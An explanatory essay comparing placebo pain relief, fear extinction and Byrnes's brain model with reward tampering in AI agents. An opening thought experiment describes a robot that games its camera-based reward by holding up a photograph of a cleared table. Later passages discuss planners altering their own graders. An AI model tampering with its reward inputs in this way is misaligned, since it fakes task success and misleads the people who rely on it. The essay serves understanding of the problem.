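# How brains and AI systems influence their own reward inputs: placebo, fear extinction and appetite compared with reward tampering

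## What does it mean for an agent to influence its own reward inputs?

A learning agent adjusts its behaviour in response to a signal that marks some outcomes as better than others. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of computer science that studies such agents, this signal is called reward. Some mechanism computes the reward from inputs, such as nerve signals from the skin and tongue in an animal, or camera images and program outputs in a machine. An agent influences its own reward inputs when what it does, expects or believes changes them. In a trivial sense every agent does this constantly, as when an animal eats and changes its taste signal. The interesting cases are those in which the input changes even though the fact it normally tracks has not.

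The placebo effect is one such case. A patient with a sore back takes a sugar pill that her doctor has described as a strong painkiller. She feels less pain, although nothing in her back has healed. Her expectation of relief has changed either the pain signal itself or the way her brain evaluates that signal.

The matching case from machine learning is a thought experiment in which an engineer wants a robot to clear a dinner table. She writes a program that compares each image from the robot's camera with a photograph of a cleared table and gives a reward between 0 and 1, higher for a closer match. The robot finds the photograph, holds it in front of the lens and keeps receiving a reward of 1 while the plates stay on the table.

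The patient did not plan her pain relief and probably could not have produced it by deciding to. Natural selection may well have built the mechanism by which expectation eases pain, whereas the engineer would call the robot's behavior a fault. Influence covers both cases, while tampering covers only changes outside the range that a designer intended.

### Reward and the prediction of reward

The robot is the easier of the two to analyze because someone specified its parts. Its reward function is the engineer's program, a fixed rule that turns information about the situation into a number, the reward, that drives learning. Its reward input is the information the program reads, here a stream of camera images. In symbols, r = R(x), where r is the reward, x is the input and R is the rule. The trick with the photograph changed x but not R.

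The robot also has a world model, the learned part that represents tables, plates and photographs and predicts what will happen. The world model holds a belief state, its current summary of what is probably true given everything the robot has observed. When the photograph is against the lens, the camera shows a bare table, but a good world model still places the plates where they were, since nobody has moved them. So the belief state can be right while the reward input is wrong. If the engineer's program had read the belief state instead of the camera, the photograph would have produced no reward. But the reward would then have depended on a part of the robot that learning keeps changing, which would have caused other problems.

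The value function is a learned estimate of the future reward from a situation or plan. Textbooks usually write it as V(b) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], the expected sum of the rewards that follow from belief state b, where γ is a little below 1 so that distant rewards count for less. While the robot's arm is still reaching for the photograph, the reward is low but the value is already high. If the reward then fails to come, perhaps because a shadow spoils the match, the estimate was too high, and learning lowers it in proportion to the error r + γV(b′) − V(b), where b′ is the belief state one step later. The activity of some dopamine neurons in animals closely tracks this error. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, that finding strengthened the case for a useful framework for reinforcement learning.

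In an animal, reward and value are much harder to tell apart. A burst of neural activity at the sight of food might be a reward, a forecast of one, or a correction to an earlier forecast. Slides from 2026 by de Font Reaulx also distinguish the reward signal from what the agent pursues. On this view, which they call evidentialism, a reward signal is evidence about a quantity that the mind represents and pursues, and the value function is the long-term expectation of that quantity. Such an agent would gain little by faking the signal, since doing so would only give it bad evidence.

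### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a model of how these parts fit together in a brain. He presents this hypothesis as what he currently believes, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus on it.

He divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It learns from scratch, meaning its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is made up of genetically specified circuits. These circuits run reflexes and drives, and they supply the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

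Learned concepts and innate circuits need an interface, as an example from mice shows. An expanding dark shape overhead is often a bird of prey, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The genome could not have used the visual cortex as the detector. The cortex may well learn to recognize these shapes, but the neurons that do so differ from one mouse to the next, so the genome has no fixed target to connect to. The same is true of concepts like "painkiller", "debt" or "an important colleague". Yet people do react to such ideas with a racing heart or a sinking stomach, so learned concepts must somehow reach innate circuits.

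Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each learns to forecast one innate signal. Their forecasts feed into a loop, which he illustrates with someone downstairs who feels cold and thinks of putting on a sweater that is in the bedroom upstairs.

First, a thought forms as a pattern of activity across much of the cortex. The world model limits which thoughts are possible, so the person can imagine wearing the sweater but cannot choose to believe that it is already on. The learned predictors then score the thought. One predicts warmth, another a sweet taste, and others goosebumps, the stress hormone cortisol, or crying. They can draw on anything active in the cortex, so planning to eat candy is enough to raise the predicted sweetness before any candy is in sight. Another predictor estimates valence, Byrnes's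 word for how good or bad the thought is overall.

Next, hard-wired circuits in the Steering Subsystem combine this scorecard with their own sensing of pain, taste and metabolic state. They then trigger hormones and reflex movements and set the actual valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and begins to control the muscles, but if it is strongly negative, another thought replaces it. The circuits also send each predictor a teaching signal, in effect the score it should have given, and the predictor adjusts.

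Byrnes points out that generating good plans and grading them are conflicting learning tasks. If the process that searches for highly graded plans could also adjust the grader, it would soon set every grade to the maximum. People can game their own rewards to some extent, but a theory of the brain has to explain why they do not all do so permanently within minutes of birth. In this model, they don't because the innate circuits, rather than the planner, supply the separate teaching signal that trains the predictors.

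### Defer mode and override mode

The climb upstairs takes thirty seconds, and the person is cold the whole time. The brainstem has not yet received any evidence that something good is coming. What motivates the person to keep climbing?

In Byrnes's model, the innate circuit has two modes. In defer mode it outputs the learned predictor's forecast, and in override mode it ignores the forecast and outputs its own value. While a person climbs the stairs to get a sweater, the circuit is in defer mode, so the forecast of a good outcome becomes the actual valence and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, warmth and touch supply direct evidence, and the circuit switches to override mode.

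Let P(t) be the forecast at time t, G(t) the value that the circuit computes for itself, and S(t) the circuit's output, which is also the teaching signal. In override mode S(t) = G(t), and in defer mode S(t) = P(t). The predictor learns to match the output a moment ahead, say 0.3 seconds, so its error is S(t + 0.3) − P(t). In defer mode the error is P(t + 0.3) − P(t), which is zero as long as the situation does not change, so the predictor learns nothing, even if its forecast is wrong. When new information changes the forecast, the later value corrects the earlier one, which RL researchers call temporal-difference learning. Overrides add information that the forecast did not supply, and with enough experience the predictor learns to forecast the next override, even a distant one.

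Such a predictor can learn to look further ahead than 0.3 seconds because the world model keeps the same idea active over longer periods. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a predictor that learns to link the idea to food at the first bite will also predict food during the bus ride. If it could only extend its predictions in steps of 0.3 seconds, a person would need about ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month in advance.

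Byrnes expects the real switch to work more like a weighted average, S = wG + (1 − w)P, where w varies from moment to moment, than like an all-or-nothing choice. Each signal also has its own setting, so a brain can defer on valence while overriding on goosebumps.

Defer mode is the simplest way for this kind of agent to influence its own reward inputs. A person who holds a cracker expects to salivate, and the expectation produces the saliva. Innate rules limit how long an unfounded expectation can last. In Byrnes's toy example, a circuit controls the release of digestive enzymes. If there is food in the mouth and too little enzyme, the circuit overrides the expectation and increases release. If it has been signalling for enzyme release for a long time and no food has come, it overrides the expectation and reduces release.

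An override need not depend on outside facts either, because the innate calculation can take learned predictions as inputs. Byrnes cites the Dead Sea salt experiment, in which animals had learned to expect an intensely salty taste to be bad. When an animal is short of salt, the innate circuit combines a different forecast, that salt is coming, with its own sensing of the deficit, and produces a strongly positive valence that overrides the bad one. Laughter is a clearer case. On Byrnes's account, an innate circuit triggers laughter, which is pleasant, when mild signs of danger coincide with signs of safety. Someone alone in bed can produce both sets of signs by remembering a joke, and the resulting pleasure is a real override even though nothing in the room caused it.

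This blurs the line between reward and value. Valence works like a reward when someone stubs a toe and like a value function on the stairs, and Byrnes describes it as a mixture of the two. His value function also differs from the textbook version because it predicts the next override instead of adding up all future ones. His reason is that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. The more important difference is that reward in his model also depends on what the animal is thinking, while textbook reward depends only on actions and states of the world.

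### How clean is the division?

People get over a fear of spiders, worry makes the heart race with no danger in sight, and a placebo pill eases pain. If the cortex can start, stop and turn down the reactions of the hypothalamus and brainstem, a critic can fairly ask in what sense those reactions are hard-wired. The division between a part of the brain that learns and a part that does not would then be little more than a convenient way to draw the diagram.

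Byrnes replies that learned predictions are ordinary inputs to the innate circuit and don't change its rules, just as the rules in a tax program stay the same whatever figures the accountant enters, even if some are estimates. His earlier essay *Inner alignment in the brain* showed the cortex controlling hormone release directly, but he added a note a year later to say that the cortex only sends a recommendation to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which may or may not act on it. He also rejects the idea that the subsystems are two competing agents, and compares them to interlocking gears in one machine. So when a thought changes an innate reaction, the cortex has not overridden the brainstem, because the thought could not have lasted without a favourable valence from the Steering Subsystem.

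The reply is sound as far as it goes, but if every influence of the cortex counts as an input, then no demonstration of such influence can be evidence against the model. Byrnes also concedes that it can be somewhat arbitrary which side a connection from cortex to brainstem belongs to. Evidence that the innate circuits themselves store open-ended learned content would count against the model, for example if a particular hypothalamic cell group came to represent spiders in one person and dentists in another.

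Other critics object from the opposite side. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch. Researchers who describe evolution as a kind of pretraining would probably deny it too. If they are right, the cortex starts life with some concepts, and the genome would depend less on learned predictors to reach them.

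The best anatomical evidence for Byrnes's division between learning and steering regions comes from counts of cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review article that has not yet been peer-reviewed, draws on atlases of the whole mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum hold most of the neurons, but the greatest variety of cell types is in the hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring deep regions. This is what one would expect if the learning regions repeat a general-purpose unit many times while the steering regions need a specialised circuit for each job. The counts don't test whether learned predictors exist in the form Byrnes describes, or whether innate circuits switch between deferring to those predictors and overriding them.

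The support for those parts is thinner. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory and cites the fruit fly, whose brain has about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of its learning centre, much as separately taught predictors would require. But it still calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes has said that he worked through the predictor circuit in his head and never simulated it, and in 2024 he discarded much of his earlier anatomy as wrong. The model is most useful for showing where learning could act on a reward, and it can still do this even if it gets many anatomical details wrong.

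### Three places where learning can enter

Between the world and the reward, learning can change the sensory signal, a learned estimate that feeds into the innate circuit, or the circuit's own gain or threshold. In a simplified model, the circuit's output is g(x + P − θ), where x is the sensory signal, P the learned estimate, θ the threshold and g the gain. With x = 6, P = 2, θ = 3 and g = 1, the output is 5. It falls to 3 if x drops to 4, if P drops to 0, or if θ rises to 5. An observer who sees only the weaker reaction cannot tell which of these changes caused it.

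An agent can change the sensory signal before the innate circuit receives it. The robot did this by covering its lens. A brain can do it internally, because nerve fibres run down towards the incoming signal as well as up from it. Metko's *How Do Pain Pathways Drive the Placebo Effect?* summarises a mouse study by Livrizzi and colleagues, who adapted a human placebo procedure and found connections from the cortex that control the release of the body's own opioids in the brainstem. The sugar pill belongs in this category if those opioids weaken the pain signal on its way in, but with the learned estimates if the signal arrives at full strength and only its evaluation changes.

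A learned estimate doesn't change the signals from the senses, but it changes the other inputs to the reward circuit. The simplest example is deferring to a forecast. A better-documented example is found in young songbirds, where the estimate is a memory. According to the Asterisk essay, their dopamine neurons fire depending on whether the note a bird has just sung is closer to its tutor's song or further from it, so the reward is based on a template the bird had to learn. The equivalent in machines is a reward function that takes the output of a trained system as input, either alone or combined with signals that do not depend on the world model.

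Gain and threshold belong to the innate circuit itself. Learning-from-scratch is only one kind of change in a brain.

Byrnes's revised series compares the other kinds to variables in an ordinary computer program, such as a player's health in a video game. Chen and Macosko list puberty, body fat and social dominance as triggers that change the relative strength of innate drives. Similarly, when a songbird sings to a mate, the circuits that generate its error signals go quiet. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes imagines a rule that weakens future reactions to spiders whenever a feeling of safety follows one within three seconds, though he says he does not know whether such rules exist.

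Experiments can roughly separate these three kinds of change. A recording taken upstream of the innate circuit shows whether the sensory signal has changed. A learned estimate depends on context, so its effect should reverse as soon as the agent's beliefs change, for instance when the doctor admits the tablet was sugar. A shifted gain or threshold should outlast the change of belief and also appear in situations the agent has never connected with the original one.

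Changes to gain and threshold are also closest to the border between altering a reward function's inputs and altering the function itself, a distinction AI safety researchers use to classify kinds of tampering. Byrnes's model includes no special safeguard against crossing that border. In this model, a person could think "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem", the learned predictors would score the thought like any other, and the person would go ahead if the innate circuits returned a positive valence.

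## Does placebo pain relief change the pain signal or only the judgement of it?

Nociception is the activity of nerves that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue. Physiologists distinguish it from pain, the experience that usually follows. The sugar pill that eased the patient's back could have reduced her nociception or only her pain.

Placebos probably change both the pain signal and the judgement of it. In rodents, there is good evidence that expectation engages the brainstem system that suppresses incoming pain signals. In people, there is only limited evidence that placebos weaken the signal, and most of the relief they report seems to arise later, in the parts of the brain that evaluate it.

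### The route from the cortex to the spinal cord

Pain fibres from the skin end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's gray matter. Neurons there carry the signal up to the brainstem and thalamus, and others carry it on to the cortex. Büchel, Geuter and colleagues (2014), in *Placebo Analgesia*, describe a second, descending pathway. It starts in the anterior insula and the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain's inner surface. It passes through the amygdala and hypothalamus to the periaqueductal gray (PAG), a column of cells in the midbrain. The PAG projects heavily to the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM), lower in the brainstem, and the RVM increases or decreases transmission in the dorsal horn.

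The PAG can suppress pain. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain*, a review, traces the discovery to 1964, when Tsou and Jang injected morphine into the PAG of rabbits and greatly reduced their responses to painful stimuli. Electrical stimulation of the PAG later did the same in rats, and surgeons soon tried it on patients with intractable pain. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, reversed the relief, so the stimulation must have released the body's own opioids. According to another review, *The role of endogenous opioid neuropeptides in neurostimulation-driven analgesia*, inhibitory cells normally hold back the PAG's output neurons, and opioids quiet these cells, freeing the output neurons to fire.

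These experiments do not show whether a belief can activate the same mechanism. Brain scans alone cannot easily settle that, because the PAG also responds strongly to pain. A change in its activity during placebo relief could mean that it is suppressing the pain signal or that it is receiving a weaker one.

### Cutting the route in rodents

In a 2026 study in Neuron, Giulia Livrizzi and colleagues interrupted the route at several points. As Metko explains, they gave mice morphine in particular surroundings, along with a painful stimulus. They later returned the mice to similar surroundings and injected only saline. They measured pain by how long a mouse took to pull its paw away from a painful device, and the trained mice took longer.

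Inhibiting the input to the PAG from the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex reduced this placebo relief, but inhibiting the input from the anterior insula did not. Blocking the connection from the PAG to the RVM weakened relief from both the placebo and real morphine. The cortical input therefore matters specifically for the placebo. This fits Byrnes's picture of a cortex that makes recommendations to innate circuits, since a drug acting directly on the PAG can relieve pain without that input.

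According to Neuroscience News' *The Brain Circuitry of Placebo Pain Relief*, which reprints the paper's abstract, training increased the amount of opioid that a painful stimulus released in the ventrolateral PAG, the lower side part of the column. The researchers then blocked opioid receptors at that site during the test, using a form of naloxone that becomes active only under light, and found that both placebo and morphine relief depended on opioid signalling there. Placebo relief also extended to kinds of pain that the training had not included, and mice trained before an injury had lasting placebo relief after it.

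Two other rodent studies support this. *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia* reports that suppressing the pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the PAG blocked placebo relief in rats. In *Convergent state-control of endogenous opioid analgesia*, the opioid-releasing cells of the ventrolateral PAG drove pain relief during placebo tests, during recovery from injury and in response to learned predictions of danger. Placebos seem to act through a system that also relieves pain when a threat makes it risky for an animal to attend to a wound.

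Chen, Niehaus and colleagues published causal evidence on placebo circuits in *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief* (2024), two years before the Livrizzi study, which Metko calls the first such evidence. They trained mice without using a drug. For three days the mice explored two connected chambers with warm floors at 30 °C. For the next three days the floor of the first chamber was painfully hot, at 48 °C, so the mice learned that crossing into the second brought relief. On the seventh day the team heated both floors to 48 °C. The ten trained mice still preferred the second chamber, and once there they licked their paws, reared and jumped later than nine untrained mice did. The relief lasted about 45 seconds, and giving the mice naloxone on the test day abolished it.

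Chen and colleagues then recorded from neurons that run from the rostral anterior cingulate cortex to the pontine nucleus, a relay to the cerebellum with no established role in pain. These neurons became more active as trained mice crossed towards where they expected relief, and 58% of the cells tracked across days were more active than before training. Painful heat and pressure had no significant effect on them, so they seem to represent the expectation of relief rather than the pain. Inhibiting this pathway with light during the test removed much of the relief. Activating it in untrained mice made them slower to withdraw from a hot plate and less sensitive to a poke with a fine filament.

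These experiments show that the cingulate neurons cause relief, but not where the relief takes effect. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the cerebellum may act indirectly on the PAG, which would join their pathway to the one that Livrizzi's team studied. Paw withdrawal is better evidence. It is largely a spinal reflex, so a slower withdrawal suggests a change at or near the spinal cord. However, the brain could also cause this delay by damping the motor side of the reflex.

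### Looking for a weaker signal in people

Eippert, Finsterbusch and colleagues (2009) ran the most direct human test, reported in *Direct Evidence for Spinal Cord Involvement in Placebo Analgesia*. They scanned the spinal cords of 15 healthy young men and analysed the data from 13. They put two identical inactive creams on each man's forearm and told him that one contained lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. In training, they heated the skin under the control cream to a level the man had rated 80 out of 100 for pain, but secretly heated the skin under the supposed lidocaine only to a level he had rated 40. In the test, they heated both patches to a level he had rated 60.

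The men rated the heat at 71.1 on average under the control cream and 52.3 under the fake lidocaine, a reduction of 26%. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for nerve activity, also showed a weaker response in the dorsal horn. If that result is right, expectation weakened the pain signal at its first relay in the central nervous system.

The spinal result is much weaker than the result for the ratings. Its P value of 0.046 (t = 1.81, 12 degrees of freedom) is one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give roughly 0.09. The reduction comes from a single point, the one that responded most strongly to pain, and Eippert and colleagues did not correct their imaging threshold for the number of points examined. They also acknowledge that they did not test harmless touch, so the placebo may have reduced all input from that patch of skin rather than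 pain in particular.

Brainstem imaging gives some indirect evidence that placebo relief changes the pain signal. *Placebo pain relief works differently across human body, study finds* (2025), a University of Sydney release, describes a study by Lewis Crawford and colleagues in which 93 people underwent similar training with a fake cream. Up to 61% reported less pain where the cream had been. Relief in the face was associated with activity in the upper parts of the PAG and RVM, and relief in an arm or leg with activity in the lower parts. A system that filters signals from particular parts of the body should have this kind of map, whereas a general improvement in mood would not need one.

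Crawford's team disagrees with the mouse researchers about the chemistry of placebo relief. They attribute it to a neighbouring part of the PAG, the lateral column, which they say works without opioids and may use cannabinoids instead. The type of training does not obviously explain the disagreement, because naloxone also abolished relief in Chen's mice, which were trained with changes in heat rather than morphine.

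### What the large imaging samples show

If placebos greatly weakened the signal in the spinal cord, the brain regions that receive it should respond less. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data* (Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues, 2021) pooled scans of 603 healthy people from 20 experiments. According to a summary in the journal column *Pandora's Box*, placebos reduced activity in the insula, the habenula, the cerebellum and parts of the thalamus, and increased it in frontal and parietal regions. Some of these areas process incoming pain signals, but they also take part in emotion and decision-making, so a fall in their activity does not show which process changed.

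In 2018 Zunhammer, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager had asked a narrower question, whether placebos reduce the Neurologic Pain Signature, using data from the same number of people and experiments. The signature is a pattern of activity across the brain that closely follows the intensity of a painful stimulus and responds little to other unpleasant experiences. Placebos reduced pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations but reduced the signature by only 0.08. The gap is large, but these figures don't directly show what share of the relief comes from a weaker pain signal, because noise in a brain measure shrinks any effect.

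Noise is probably not the main reason for it. Researchers have since scanned 392 people in one experiment with a fake painkilling cream. The cream lowered ratings of heat pain almost as much as turning the heat down by one degree. The signature responded to the one-degree difference but showed no reliable change with the cream, and a statistical comparison favoured "no effect" by about 23 to 1. The cream did reduce a second pattern of brain activity, which predicts pain ratings after accounting for the strength of the stimulus.

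For ordinary experimental placebos in healthy people, most of the change appears to be in how they judge the pain. The rodent results are compatible with this, because rodent studies mainly measure reflexes and escape behaviour, which the brainstem closely controls, while a person's rating also depends on attention, memory and perhaps a wish to please the experimenter. Training rodents with morphine may also engage the descending route more strongly than giving people a placebo cream for a few minutes. Placebos could also reduce the spinal signal in people by an amount too small for whole-brain measures to detect.

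### Felt pain as a weighted average

Büchel and colleagues propose that the brain treats pain as an estimate, which it makes by combining what it expects with what the nerves report. In the simplest version,

F = kE + (1 − k)N, with k = p_E / (p_E + p_N).

Here F is the felt pain, E is the expected pain and N is the pain that the incoming signal would cause by itself. The weight k depends on the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the expectation, p_E, and of the signal, p_N. When both follow normal distributions, this average is the best estimate under Bayes' theorem.

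Suppose a stimulus would normally feel like 60 out of 100 and a person expects 30 after taking a pill. If the expectation and the signal both have a standard deviation of 10, the weight on the expectation, k, is 0.5 and the person feels 45. If past treatments have worked erratically, so that the expectation has a standard deviation of 20, k falls to 0.2 and the person feels 54. The relief drops from 15 points to 6, although the person expects the same relief in both cases.

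*The periaqueductal gray and Bayesian integration in placebo analgesia* (Grahl, Onat and Büchel, 2018) tested this prediction on 62 people with a fake electrical nerve treatment. During training, the treatment seemed to bring steady relief to one group and variable relief to the other, with the same average. Everyone then received identical heat with and without the treatment. The steady group rated the pain 6.95 points lower with the treatment, and the variable group rated it 1.16 points lower. This comparison is less convincing because it leaves out 13 people in whom the training had not produced the intended difference in precision. Across all 62, the relief the formula predicted correlated with the relief people reported (r = 0.441).

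The model also fitted the ratings better than one that ignored the training. This is a weak test, and for 24 people neither model was clearly better. A stronger test would compare it with a plain average that uses the same fixed weight for everyone.

The formula may also help explain why some people get no relief. In *Direct comparisons of neural activity during placebo analgesia and nocebo hyperalgesia*, only 22 of 46 people responded to a placebo cream, although the others expected just as much relief. Under the formula, two people with the same expectation may give it different weights. But researchers can't explain a result with a weight they inferred only after seeing it, so they need an independent measure of precision, as in Grahl's training procedure.

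Even a perfect fit would not show where the averaging happens. Büchel and colleagues suggest that it happens at many levels, with each level sending predictions to the one below, down to the spinal cord. Grahl and colleagues found that activity in the PAG and RVM varied with the precision of people's expectations, which suggests that at least some of the weighting happens in the brainstem.

### Where placebo enters

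Placebo pain relief acts at two of the three places where learning can affect an innate reaction. The larger effect, at least in people, comes from a learned estimate that changes how the brain evaluates a nearly unchanged signal. A smaller effect probably changes the sensory signal itself, through the periaqueductal gray (PAG) and the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM).

Placebo relief differs from a change in the pain circuit's own gain, although the RVM acts on the dorsal horn much like a volume control. Such a change would persist and carry over to other settings. Chen's trained mice lost their relief within a minute on a floor that stayed hot, and outside the test box they were as sensitive to pain as untrained mice. The learned association lasted at least a week and could produce the relief again when the mice returned to the box.

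Nobody in these experiments was trying to feel less pain, and whether a person could do so on purpose is a separate question. But the weighted average makes the effect partly self-sustaining, because people who believe in the pill feel less pain and then take that as evidence that it works.

### Why evolution might allow it

A false belief can reduce pain, even though pain protects the body, partly because the brain relies on expectations that are usually correct. In the example where expectation and signal are equally precise, their average has a standard deviation of about 7, compared with 10 for the signal alone. A brain that uses its expectations will therefore judge most injuries more accurately, though a sugar pill will occasionally mislead it.

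The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave a more specific reason in his essay *Great Expectations* (2002). He argued that pain, fever and immune responses are defences that use energy or keep an animal from doing other things, so the body must ration them. Pain makes an injured animal rest and guard the wound, but this matters less once the animal is safe or has help. Expectation is therefore useful information about how much defence is needed. A doctor's reassurance is a sign that the danger is passing, and a placebo works by imitating that sign.

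The main objection to Humphrey's account is that placebos seem to do much less for healing than for symptoms. If expectation controlled all of the body's defences, a convincing sugar pill should help people clear infections and close wounds, but the solid evidence is mostly for symptoms that patients report, such as pain and nausea. The account may be right about pain but overstate how much of the body's defence responds to belief.

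Pete Trimmer and colleagues built a mathematical model of a similar idea in 2013. In their model, an animal with an infection can fight it immediately, which uses energy, or wait. It does better to wait when food is scarce, because fighting may kill it, and to fight immediately when conditions are good. A sign that conditions have improved should therefore trigger recovery, even though the infection is the same. Siberian hamsters behave roughly this way, mounting a stronger immune response when their cage lighting imitates long summer days.

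The model shows that such a rule would be advantageous, but it covers immune responses to infection, which last long enough for food supplies to change. Chen's mice gained and lost their relief in under a minute, which is hard to explain as a decision about energy reserves. Fast pain relief may not need its own evolutionary explanation, because it could be a by-product of a general habit of combining expectation with evidence, which also seems to operate in vision and hearing.

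## Does fear extinction remove an innate reaction or hold it back?

Placebo relief can fade within a minute, but the loss of a fear can last much longer. Learning may therefore have changed the innate fear reaction itself, not only the prediction that triggers it.

The evidence comes from two kinds of experiment that people often confuse. In one, mice learn to fear a tone that is followed by an electric shock, and then the shocks stop. In the other, mice flee a dark shape expanding overhead the first time they see it, without having learned to, and later stop fleeing.

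Neither kind of learning removes the innate reaction. After extinction, a mouse stops fearing the tone because it has formed a memory of safety that competes with its memory of the shock. When a mouse learns not to flee the shape, its escape circuit is more strongly inhibited from outside the cortex.

### A memory of safety that competes with the fear

Researchers teach a rat or mouse to fear a tone by sounding it just before they shock the animal's feet. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the animal freeze, stopping all movement except breathing. If the researchers then keep sounding the tone without the shock, the freezing declines. This decline is called extinction, and most researchers think exposure therapy for phobias works the same way.

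The simplest theory is that extinction is unlearning. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic account of conditioning, V is the strength of the association between tone and shock. Each trial changes V by α(λ − V), where α is the learning rate and λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not. With α = 0.2, an association that starts at 1 falls to 0.07 after 12 tones without shock and below 0.01 after 24. Almost none of the fear would remain, and only new pairings of tone and shock could bring it back.

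Extinguished fear returns without new pairings, and *The computational nature of memory modification* describes three ways this happens. Patel, Tat and colleagues (2026) showed two of them in the same five mice in *Dopamine Response to Unexpected Aversive Outcomes Drives the Return of Extinguished Fear*. The mice had six pairings of tone and shock, then 24 tones without shock over two days, then a week's break. They froze again at the first tone after the break, which is spontaneous recovery. The next day the team gave them a single shock with no tone, and the freezing came back once more, which is reinstatement. Every mouse received this shock, so the team could not rule out that some of the second return was also spontaneous recovery.

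The third way is renewal. An animal learns to fear a tone in one room, undergoes extinction in another, and fears the tone again when it returns to the first. According to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, researchers have found renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons, with rewards as well as threats.

The old association must therefore survive extinction. The usual explanation is that the animal forms a new memory that the tone is now safe, which competes with the old memory whenever the tone sounds. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* offers a rival account that keeps more of the classic theory. In one of its models, the extinction room comes to inhibit fear, and this inhibition decays with time. This model predicts that fear should recover less over a delay if the animal is tested in a different room from the one used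 for extinction. The paper describes this prediction as apparently untested. Both accounts hold that the fear is still there but suppressed.

At least part of the safety memory seems to be stored in the amygdala. In *Amygdala Reward Neurons Form and Store Fear Extinction Memory*, Kim, Tonegawa and Zhang traced it to neurons that also respond to reward. The Picower Institute at MIT has since described a study in which dopamine prompted these neurons to encode the memory. The overlap with reward may help explain why it feels good to realize that a danger has passed.

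The recent paper *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells* challenges the idea that the fear memory always survives extinction. It reports that physically restraining animals after extinction prevented relapse, apparently by raising dopamine around the amygdala cells that hold the memory. Relapse would show that some trace of the memory had survived, but a lack of relapse is weak evidence that the memory is gone, because stronger suppression could also keep the fear from returning.

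### Registering a shock that does not come

Extinction begins when an expected shock doesn't come, so the brain must compare events with expectations. Dopamine neurons appear to carry the result. In the error formula for learning, r + γV(b′) − V(b), the tone might give the situation a value V(b) of −1 because a shock usually follows. If the tone ends with no shock, r and V(b′) are both 0 and the error is +1, as it would be after an unexpected reward. Once the mouse stops expecting a shock, V(b) is 0 and so is the error.

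Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning*, found this pattern in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons. During the first ten tones without shock, 10 of 40 probable dopamine neurons fired more when the shock was due, compared with only 3 during the last ten tones. In another ten mice, those with a larger dopamine signal early in the session lost more of their fear by the end (correlation 0.83).

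The team then changed the signal with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. When they silenced dopamine neurons at the moment the expected shock did not come, the mice kept freezing throughout the session. The next day the mice froze as much at the first tone as they had before extinction began, but without the silencing they learned at a normal rate. Silencing the same neurons between tones had no such effect.

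Extra stimulation at the moment of the missing shock made freezing decline faster and left a stronger memory of safety the next day, but the original fear remained. When the team returned the mice to the room where they had been shocked, the stimulated mice froze as much as the others.

A predictor could learn this in Byrnes's defer mode. While the tone sounds, nothing contradicts the forecast of a shock. When the tone ends without a shock, the forecast drops, and the predictor learns from that drop. The learning signal therefore depends entirely on what the mouse expected. The recordings fit this account but do not favor it over others, since any system that learns from prediction errors would show the same pattern.

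In *A dopaminergic switch for fear to safety transitions*, Luo, Uematsu and colleagues (2018) silenced dopamine neurons in rats when an expected shock did not come. The rats lost much less of their fear, but they still lost some. The team also tested whether silencing might be unpleasant in itself and so take the place of the missing shock. It probably was not, because a tone paired only with silencing did not become frightening.

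Dopamine's effect also depends on where it is released. When Luo's team silenced dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region involved in motivation, the rats' fear declined normally but had returned by the next day. Silencing the fibres in the prefrontal cortex strengthened the rats' memory of safety, and silencing them in the amygdala made no difference. The amygdala result seems to conflict with the study that the Picower Institute described, although silencing all the fibres there could hide opposite effects on different groups of cells.

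In later work, Patel and colleagues conclude that dopamine in the core of the accumbens marks unexpected changes of any kind, not only improvements. In their laboratory's earlier experiments, boosting dopamine there at the moment when an expected shock didn't come impaired extinction. In their new experiment, the reminder shock also raised dopamine there. Stimulating the dopamine fibres during that shock brought back more of the fear, and silencing them largely prevented its return.

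These results may be compatible with Luo's, because his team traced the helpful effect to a different part of the accumbens, the medial shell, which has its own supply of dopamine neurons. Patel's groups had only five to seven mice each, and the silenced mice received a different color of light than the control mice did.

A strain of mice that extinguishes fear poorly raises another difficulty. In *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Extinction-Deficient Mice*, Gunduz-Cinar, Fritz and colleagues (2025) found that in males of this strain, the dopamine response to the missing shock stayed abnormally high during extinction and the next day. Stimulating the dopamine neurons did not improve their extinction. An animal that keeps expecting the shock should keep producing this error signal, so the fault may lie in the regions that normally learn from it.

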